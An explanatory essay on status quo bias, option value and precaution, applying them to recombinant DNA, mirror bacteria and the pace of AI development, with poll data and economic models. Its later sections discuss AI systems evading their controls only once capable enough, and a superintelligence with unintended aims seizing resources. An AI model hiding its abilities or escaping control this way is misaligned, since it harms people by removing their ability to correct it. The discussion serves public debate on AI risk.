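Suppose that a year of testing would expose a harmful technology with probability *q* and would never flag a safe one as harmful. Waiting is then worth 2 + 6*q*, which is more than the 4 from adopting at once if the tests catch more than a third of harmful technologies. Even with perfect tests, people should adopt at once if the chance that the technology is safe is above about 86%.

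A longer future strengthens the case for a short delay. Over ten periods, permanent adoption now is worth +20 on average, while waiting for one period is worth +72, because people who wait give up one period of benefits to avoid being stuck with the harm for ten.

This argument applies to attempts that people should postpone even though they would do good on average, whereas the one about backfiring applies to attempts that would do more harm than good on average. It is also a good answer to the reversal test, since someone who wants to wait doesn't have to claim that the present state is best. But they do have to say what they expect to learn and roughly when. If they would ask for the same delay whatever the tests found, option value is not their reason.

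Keeping the status quo can also close off options. A patient who waits for better evidence about a treatment may die before it arrives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, points out that the costs of a policy or an investment can be as irreversible as its benefits, as when someone buys a fishing fleet that can't be used for anything else. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves more possibilities open, and sometimes that choice is to act.

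### How fast should a powerful technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, such as AI. In the model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to its productivity at that point, because a more capable technology is also more dangerous in the wrong hands.

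People in the model learn by watching the clock. If the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at *m*, and a disaster would arrive at a rate of *r* per year, then the chance after *t* quiet years is

*m*e^(−*rt*) / (*m*e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *m*)

In one illustration, a new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

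In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt a new technology first and the others follow as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster. They assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop, and that the old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year. Adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

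There are two reasons for a better technology to spread more slowly. First, a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. Second, a short delay matters less if most of the benefits lie far in the future. With their 4% discount rate, all the future output of the slower-growing technology is worth about 71 times its current annual output, so a year's delay loses roughly 1.4% of the total. For the faster-growing technology, the multiple is 500 and a year's delay loses 0.2%.

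The result holds only when damages are large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption in industries where the technology would still be worth using even after a disaster.

The 40 and 60 years also depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the old and new technologies are equally productive at first, so nobody gains by switching right away. Under their formula and numbers, no industry should adopt the new technology for about the first 18 years in the slower case or the first 9 in the faster one. Adoption should start earlier if the new technology is already much better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman call the model a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

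Acemoglu and Lensman's warning about private companies depends less on such details. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the industries where a disaster would hurt the public most aren't always those where it would hurt the companies. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxing the use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

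### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much their conclusions depend on this assumption. He considers harms that people discover only through use, and discover sooner when more people use the technology.

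His model can be applied to the invented example. Suppose that a share *x* of the economy adopts the technology in the first period, and that if it is harmful, people discover this with probability *x*. If adoption is permanent, the total is worth

2 + 8*x* − 6*x*²

The value is 2 if nobody adopts in the first period and 4 if everybody does. It is highest, at about 4.7, if two thirds of the economy adopts. Learning from use therefore supports a large trial here over either waiting or adopting everywhere at once.

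Gans finds that the chance to learn from use is a reason to adopt a technology faster if people can abandon it. If they can't, the same chance makes an optimist more careful, but a moderate pessimist may want to try the technology on a small scale to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

Gans is writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. A government can observe a rise in fraud and respond to it, but it can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives, or from small early harms that look nothing like the large one to come. So his argument is sound for some dangers, and Acemoglu and Lensman's is sound for others. For any particular danger, we need to ask whether tests could reveal it before the technology is in wide use.

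Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator first decides whether to let a developer release an algorithm at once or require a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide between release and withdrawal. They argue that a tax on harm would not achieve the best result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

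*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both as time passes and as a company expands it. The company can't undo an expansion. It is more willing to take risks than the public, and may also know more than the regulator. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may expand in each period and setting later caps based on new evidence. A reckless company will expand up to the cap. A company that chooses to go slower does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and this caution also benefits the public.

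They also think, in hindsight, that a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a great deal. The second reason is good, because it suggests that people did learn by doing. The first is weaker. In the invented example, waiting is the right decision even though the technology turns out to be safe four times out of five, so people who wait will usually look too cautious afterwards.

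A delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a delay in AI development would improve safety. In its scenario, an AI company developing at full speed has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of its systems. A regulator wants to cap the risk in each month but delay development by no more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

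Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with all the company's computing power devoted to safety, this would take 17.2 of the 30 months the regulator allows for the whole project. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, nobody could keep both promises. One plan that keeps them is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development path, but this requires research somewhat more productive than that minimum. At the lowest productivity that works for this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

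These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model is still useful because it separates the danger of running an AI system for another month from the danger of building a stronger one. Slowing down without more safety research adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it can increase the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a related result by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous.

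### The precautionary principle

Many governments have a rule, the precautionary principle, for dangers that scientists can't yet prove. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid a technology until its promoters have shown that it is safe.

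The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against the stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A ban can itself do serious harm, for example when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. A principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm would therefore forbid both the nuclear plants and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that are easy to picture, assume that natural things are safe, and feel a loss from the present state more than a gain they never received, so on his account the principle builds status quo bias into policy.

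The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a sensible version of the principle must also apply to precautions themselves. His version rules out a precaution when the evidence that it would do serious harm is as good as the evidence against the thing it is meant to prevent. This removes the contradiction, but it requires people to compare the risks on both sides, which is most of what Sunstein wanted.

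In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself accepts, on the basis of option value, that it is worth giving something up to avoid irreversible harm while people learn more. He also accepts that when an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, people may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case. They must still consider the precaution's drawbacks and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. He adds that irreversibility alone is a weak reason for caution, because every death and most spending are irreversible.

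Opponents of regulation can appeal to option value too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes critics who want to postpone rules against remote dangers from AI until regulators know more. That argument is good only if the technology won't have spread too far by then for regulators to act, since a government can usually repeal a rule more easily than recall software that millions of people have copied. But a bad rule can also last a long time, as the federal taxes on margarine did.

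Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues go further than Sunstein in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argue that ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, needs different treatment from ordinary losses. A gambler might stake everything on each round of a game with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average result of each round is a gain of 80%, but the chance of having any money left after 50 rounds is about 0.5%. The average is high only because it is taken over many imagined gamblers, and the few who win every round end up with enormous fortunes.

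Taleb and his colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply where a technology could ruin the whole world, and that the technology's promoters should have to show that it is safe. They limit this rule to dangers that can spread everywhere. They would apply it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power stations, because they regard a nuclear accident as a local disaster.

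A series of gambles can be disastrous even if each looks attractive. If the risk is the same in every round, a gambler who keeps playing is almost certain to be ruined. But the total risk can stay small if the risk in each round falls quickly enough. If humanity ran a 1% risk of extinction once, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on for ever, the total would stay below 2%. A single small risk that brings lasting safety may therefore be worth taking.

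A more serious problem is that doing nothing can also end in ruin. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that one can imagine almost any policy, including a precaution, leading to catastrophe. If any possibility of ruin is enough to forbid a technology, it is also enough to forbid giving up a technology that might stop a pandemic. Taleb and his colleagues answer that the principle should apply only to a few dangers that could plausibly spread without limit. The restriction is fair, but people then have to argue about which dangers are plausible.

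Genetically modified crops show how hard it is to judge when to hold back. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the approved crops were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. This doesn't refute Taleb's argument that such crops could cause a global disaster, because evidence of this kind is better at ruling out common harms than a very rare global one. But his argument also requires some reason to think that these crops could cause such a disaster and that ordinary breeding could not, and many biologists doubt that such a reason exists.

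### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what might escape from the lab. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

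In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that they agreed the work should continue under stringent guidelines, and that their decision influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health.

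These rules, issued in 1976, matched the precautions to the suspected danger. The riskiest permitted experiments needed sealed laboratories, and many had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested the suspected dangers and found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the rules within about three years, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments.

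All three conditions for waiting were met. Scientists thought an escaped organism might be impossible to recall, they could learn a lot within a few years, and the pause lasted only seven months and covered a small part of the field. Much of the evidence came from experiments that the rules allowed, so scientists learned by doing as well as by waiting. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regarded the alarm as a mistake. But the reassuring results came afterwards, so they can't show that a short pause was unreasonable in 1974.

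### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists immune evasion among their concerns. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror germ. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that mirror bacteria would have no natural predators. They might find little food they could digest, but someone could engineer them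 to digest more kinds. A news report relayed in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the scientists' conclusion that mirror cells could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm", including lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

Some of these scientists gave up their own research towards mirror life, so their warning is hard to explain by Juma's theory that people resist technologies that threaten their interests. It also does not look like a general dislike of new things.

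The case for restraint is also simpler than it was for recombinant DNA. Mirror proteins may make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. If the benefit in the invented example were +1 a period instead of +10, the technology would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 30 = −5.2 on average. People should then refuse it even if waiting would teach them nothing. This matters because some of what they need to know may be impossible to learn safely. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to find out for certain how it would spread.

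There is still time to decide whether to make mirror life. According to the Congressional Research Service, some scientists think it is more than ten years away, and making it would take a lot of money. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues) still called it hypothetical in July 2026. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make it was growing, according to BBC Science Focus, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes.

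The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for such work, according to ECOticias. Scientists disagree more about how to treat the earlier steps toward them, and banning those steps would sacrifice more because some could be useful for medicine.

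Voluntary restraint may not be enough, because a single laboratory could make the decision for everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories can make a mirror bacterium and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore treats a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start early on laws and treaties, because these take a long time, and not to rely heavily on countermeasures.

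Nield (November 2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection could help inspectors enforce a ban and doctors notice an escape early, but it would not let anyone remove bacteria that had already spread through soil and seawater.

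## What does the reversal test show about opposition to AI?

Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so we would lose little by giving them up, but AI is already part of daily life. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly one in four American adults uses a chatbot every day, yet more adults expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. Some writers think this aversion to AI is at least partly status quo bias.

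### Is fear of AI a fear of change?

The simplest version of the claim is that people overvalue what they have and avoid uncertainty, so they accept a new technology only if it looks much better than the present. Writers who argue this way point out that the public was also wary of nuclear power and genetic engineering. Many AI researchers are worried too, and the usual explanation is that clever people are good at building arguments for what they already feel.

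But people who dislike change will fear both harmful and harmless technologies, so their fear of AI doesn't tell us which kind it is. Dislike of change also doesn't explain well why some people fear AI but are enthusiastic about most other inventions. One such person replied to the economist Robin Hanson (2023), who had argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that most people have always feared change.

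After four decades among futurists, Hanson reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. They then become deeply uncomfortable, but usually reassure themselves that it is only science fiction. He argues that ChatGPT made one such future believable.

Hanson then argues that the future was always going to be strange. Human cultures are malleable, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy. He expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold within a century, so he thinks our descendants will soon have very different values from ours. If this happens fast enough, we will still be alive, and they will be more powerful than we are. People worry that AI will be *unaligned*, meaning that it won't do what we want, but Hanson thinks our human descendants would have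 been unaligned too.

Hanson makes a consistency argument much like the reversal test. Someone who dreads machines with alien values but is calm about great-grandchildren with alien values needs to explain the difference. Hanson says most people who responded to him presumed that human descendants would still share more of our values than machines would, but couldn't say much about why.

One reason to judge AI differently from human descendants is that the descendants will presumably still have bodies, childhoods and a need for company, none of which shapes a machine's aims. Another reader pointed out that everybody dies in the AI scenario, a difference Hanson had not highlighted. Hanson responds by asking how sure people are that human descendants would spare the older generation. Many generations have rejected their parents' values without killing their parents, which is some reassurance,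 although none of those changes was as fast as the one he predicts.

Someone could also accept the comparison and decide that both futures are frightening. Hanson recognizes this possibility and fears that voters will stop this change, then the next big one, until progress ends. In a second essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes only part of the fear to change itself and another part to a prejudice against metal minds. He prefers to wait to deal with the problems until people understand them better, which is sensible for problems that become apparent while people can still correct them.

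In 2026, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University, made the sharper accusation that academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because they stand to lose income and status to it. The group doesn't use the term status quo bias, but it adds that professors are conservative about the institutions they know best.

Their best example is the environment. They put a year of heavy chatbot use at about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does. Data centres had existed for decades, but environmental concern about them rose sharply only once people disliked AI for other reasons. Comparing how people react to the same harm from something they like is a good way to look for bias. The comparison works less well against concerns about the future growth of data centres, which they consider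 a stronger argument.

This accusation is closer to Juma's theory that people resist losses than to status quo bias. It also applies well beyond universities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He fears for his job, and he may be right to. Kumar and colleagues say that exposing a critic's motives refutes nothing, and they take seriously the worries about lost skills, mass unemployment and human extinction. They also think company leaders have convinced themselves of their own hype. But Ortutay and Sanders report that even some of those leaders now want development to slow down so that regulation can catch up, which is hard to attribute to a dislike of new technology.

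If people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, using it should have reassured them. Chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024, but the Pew report describes Americans, including younger adults, as deeply skeptical. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it daily. The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, with an especially sharp drop among adults under 30.

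These figures are evidence against a simple fear of the unfamiliar. But people may still be attached to the world of their childhood, as Smiley and Fisher describe, because no adult grew up with chatbots. If Smiley and Fisher are right, older people should be more negative. YouGov (2026) did find that only 18% of Americans aged 45 and over thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 28% of younger adults. But majorities in every age group thought it was advancing too quickly, so age explains only a small part of the discontent.

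### Would opponents remove the AI that exists?

The reversal test applies to a parameter that can be raised or lowered, so it can't be applied to AI in general. People who say they oppose AI may be objecting to how capable it is, how fast it is improving or how much authority it has, and the test gives different results for each.

If someone thinks more capable AI would be bad overall, the reversal test is to ask whether less capable AI would be better, or whether people should remove the systems they already use. Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans directly whether they wish AI had never been invented. The closest questions come from a November 2026 poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and that 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

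Pushing the button would leave AI at its present level. Anyone who would push it but would refuse to give up today's AI has rejected a change in both directions and has to explain why. Those who would get rid of AI altogether pass the test. The poll doesn't show how many of the 58% belong to each group, though the popularity of chatbots suggests many people would want to keep the AI they have.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. At least 13% of the sample would stop AI from advancing but did not say they wanted no superintelligent agents, although stopping now would presumably prevent such agents from ever existing. Some of these people may have been unsure or thought superintelligence had already arrived. Two months earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people may be willing to press an imaginary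 button but hesitate to support a real ban.

Somebody who wants to keep AI at its present level has a better answer to the reversal test than the critics of human enhancement had. People have experience with today's systems and weaker ones, but only forecasts about stronger ones, so a cautious person has a reason to stop at the present level in particular.

But someone who gives this answer should also have opposed today's systems in 2024, when the evidence covered only less capable ones. If they have since accepted today's systems because two years of tests and use went well, they should be ready to accept the next ones on the same terms. If they accept each system merely because it has arrived and object only to the next one, they are favoring whatever the status quo happens to be.

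Opponents of more capable AI might instead say that above some threshold of capability, people could no longer correct or switch off an AI system. Today's level would then be just one of many below the threshold. Slightly better systems should be welcome unless the threshold is close, so the disagreement would be about how close it is.

### Who has to defend the present pace?

The evidence about pace is much better. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

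Earlier polls gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of adults. Blue Rose Research (2026), which also ran the poll with the button, asked 6,594 people in March how they felt about "the current pace" of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports registered voters' views on whether the use of AI, rather than its development, was moving too quickly.

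| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of designing its March survey to test messages for Democratic candidates and of asking leading questions. But the question about pace looks neutral, and the answers are close to what other pollsters found.

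Most people in these polls want AI to advance more slowly. Because they want a change, they pass the reversal test. On the question of pace, the test puts the burden of proof on people who would reject both faster and slower progress. These people are most likely among the 19 to 30% who call the present pace about right, and few of that group can be strong opponents of AI.

People who say AI is advancing at about the right pace will find it hard to meet the reversal test, which asks them to explain why both a faster and a slower pace would be worse. The present pace results from competition between companies, the money investors will put up and the supply of computer chips, and nobody chose it because it was best for the public. Companies that bear only part of the damage from a disaster will go too fast, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue, while companies that capture only part of the benefits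 may go too slowly. These errors would cancel out only by luck. But a contented person can fairly reply that "about right" only means they have no complaint, and that they never claimed a slightly slower pace would be worse, which the pollsters didn't ask about.

Passing the test doesn't show that the majority are unbiased either, because pace is the speed at which capability changes. Suppose AI's capability is 100 and rises by 20 a year. One person wants it to rise by 10 a year, reaching 150 in five years instead of 200. Another wants it to stay at 100 for good. Both will tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but only the second wants to keep today's level and has to answer the earlier question about capability.

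To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask people what pace they think is right. Many people seem to want some progress. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation. Since 64% thought AI was moving too quickly, at least one person in seven must have held both views.

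Other poll questions make a status quo preference harder to see. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but leaving things as they were was not an option. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Supporters who would lift the pause after good test results are waiting for evidence, while those whom no test would satisfy in effect want a permanent pause.

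Polls like these can measure how many people want a slower pace, but not how many want it because of status quo bias. To find that out, researchers would need to ask the same people what they think of a change in each direction, and why. They could also run an experiment like the one on road-safety budgets, telling half of the participants that a year of safety testing before release was a proposal and the other half that it was already the law. If the second group liked the rule much more, they would have been swayed by its being the status quo, although some might just trust that lawmakers had a good reason for it.

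### Would less authority be better?

Authority depends on which decisions people leave to AI systems and whether anyone checks those decisions. In the poll Teslo describes, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. The Rutgers University survey likewise suggests that people don't much mind AI contributing to a decision, as long as it doesn't make the final one.

Under the reversal test, someone who opposes giving AI more authority should say whether it ought to have less than it has today. Many people would say yes. Employers already use AI to evaluate job applicants, and anyone who wants a person to make those decisions is asking for a change. These people pass the test, as does Sandel, who seems to want parents to have less control over their children's traits than they do now. The test challenges those who are happy for software to rank applicants and block suspicious card payments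 but want it to do no more and no less.

People who want AI to recommend but not decide may have a good reason. A system that recommends differs in kind from one that decides, because a person can still overrule the recommendation, and courts know whom to hold responsible. The value of giving AI more authority may drop sharply once it starts making decisions, so a preference for stopping there doesn't assume that the present level is best by coincidence. But AI already makes some decisions. A bank's software may block a payment before any human looks at it, and people who are content with this must be relying on some other reason, such as how easily the bank can undo a mistake.

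Medicine is a harder case. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided about AI's impact on health care. Suppose a patient wants both AI and a doctor to read a scan, even though AI has proved more accurate than doctors. This preference can be reasonable even for someone who cares only about accuracy, because the two together may catch more tumours than either would alone. To test for bias, such as loyalty to doctors for its own sake, a pollster would have to specify that adding the doctor did not change the number of errors.

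Some distrust of AI seems to be general. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults in March and found that those who wouldn't let AI handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. They may dislike AI as such, or they may apply one opinion about its reliability to every use.

Others object to AI on principle, whatever its results. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". If they mean that crossing those boundaries is wrong however well it turns out, the reversal test doesn't apply to them. The same survey found that 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Bostrom and Ord would expect this gap because they think harms are easier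 to picture than benefits, but the respondents could also be right.

### Why the verdict is weaker than for human intelligence

If nobody acts, average human intelligence will stay roughly where it is, but AI will become more capable because companies will keep improving it. Someone attached to AI's present level will want governments to intervene, while someone who prefers not to interfere will let development continue. Status quo bias can therefore lead people to support AI as well as to oppose it. An enthusiast who says that progress can't be stopped, and who wouldn't stop it even if they could, may be treating the current trend as normal only because it is current.

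The proposed change is also very large. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and people can oppose a jump of that size without believing that today's AI is the best possible. For human intelligence, the solution was to ask about small steps instead. This helps less with AI because, as Teslo notes, companies are racing towards AI that improves itself. If each small improvement speeds up the next, a person may refuse a harmless step because of where it leads.

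Another difference is that a more intelligent population would consist of people, whose aims we roughly know. An AI system's abilities serve the aims of whoever controls it, or aims the system itself has developed. Greater capability increases the effects of both good and bad uses, so its value depends on those aims.

For example, let *c* be capability, and suppose that AI is worth *c* if people keep control of it and −3*c* if they lose control. Suppose also that control gets harder as capability rises, so that the chance of losing it is *c*/40. The expected value is

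*c*(1 − *c*/40) − 3*c*(*c*/40) = *c* − *c*²/10

which is highest when *c* is 5. Raising capability from 5 to 10 would lose 2.5. If better safety methods halved the chance of losing control, the expected value would be *c* − *c*²/20, the best level would be 10, and the same increase would gain 1.25. Someone can thus oppose more capable AI this year and favour it later without any change in values. This doesn't show that today's level is best, but it does show that "Should AI be more capable?" has no fixed answer until we know how well people can control it.

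Bostrom and Ord avoided a similar problem by assuming that their treatment was medically safe. For AI, the corresponding assumption would be that the systems work as intended and everyone benefits, but much of the dispute is about whether that will happen. Teslo describes a poll that comes close to this assumption, because its questions were about futures that AI companies regard as success. Even so, 65% of respondents opposed a world without work and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, which Teslo calls a rejection of "AI gone right".

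If status quo bias affects opinions about AI, it should show up in answers like these. But the changes are again enormous, and someone can dread a world without work while welcoming a four-day week. Teslo suggests that people sense they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them. Respondents who reason this way do not accept that such a future has gone right, much as some people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they think it might break down.

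### A fault in every chip

A double reversal test for AI could start with a defect in the world's computer chips that lowers the capability of every AI system from 100 to 90. Hospital software begins to miss tumours it used to find. Nobody can repair the chips quickly, but engineers have a new software design that permanently adds 10 points. Most people would want hospitals to install it. Years later, chips without the defect are about to replace the old ones, which will raise capability to 110. Should anyone weaken the software to keep capability at 100?

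For hospital software, most people would surely say no. They have accepted that 110 is better than 100, so it is hard to see why they should have objected to the new design before the defect appeared. The thought experiment is an effective argument against someone who opposes every improvement to every AI system.

The test is less effective against a worry about general-purpose systems. Keeping human intelligence at 100 meant poisoning the water or operating on healthy brains, but an AI company could keep its system at 100 by changing a setting. Nobody would find that absurd, and a careful regulator might require it until somebody had tested the system at 110. The years of good behaviour would be only modest reassurance, because the new design had run only at an effective 100. A system that could get around its controls only at 110 would have looked harmless the whole time.

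The story also leaves out who owns the new design. If one company does, it could have systems that no rival or government can match once the defect is gone. People might have accepted that advantage while hospitals were failing and still want to undo it later.

A similar case about pace poses no problem for the majority, who think AI is moving too fast. Suppose a chip shortage halves the speed of AI development, and a government could restore it with subsidies. The majority would welcome the shortage and refuse the subsidies. Someone who thinks today's pace is right should want the subsidies, and should want them withdrawn when the shortage ends. If they would keep the subsidies then and let development speed up, they don't really think today's pace is best.

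The chip story also cannot support a jump to superintelligence. The defect would have to be severe enough to cancel out the whole jump, and the only remedy would be a design that became superintelligent once the defect was gone. Many people would rather have bad software, or none, than install that design. Since they would never make the first intervention, we could not ask them whether they would reverse it.

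## Does the risk of unrecoverable loss justify delaying transformative AI?

Bostrom and Ord, who devised the reversal test, also helped found the study of *existential risk*, the risk of a disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Both have defended some new technologies and warned about others, so their worries about AI are hard to attribute to a general dislike of change.

People usually make a technology safer by using it, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it, as the American government eventually did with leaded petrol. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that this trial-and-error approach fails for a danger that could wipe everyone out, because nobody would be left to learn from the first error. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but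 an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny would also count. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten.

The worry is about *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It is especially about the strongest form, *superintelligence*, which would far exceed human ability.

### The case for a halt

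Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an uncompromising case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can therefore behave well in training while having aims its makers never wanted. They compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners.

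Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and that people would be too weak to stop it from taking them. Developers can correct a weak system that misbehaves. But they would have to build the first system strong enough to take over without ever having tested one, and if they got it wrong they couldn't correct it, much as engineers can't repair a space probe after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide treaty that would ban progress towards superintelligence, including research into more efficient methods. Inspectors would monitor anyone with more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

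They are almost certain that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and many AI researchers think they are far too confident. A system trained largely on human writing may end up with aims close enough to ours, or people may learn to use weaker systems to check stronger ones. But a delay could be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only one in ten, depending on what we would lose by waiting and how much of the danger the delay would remove.

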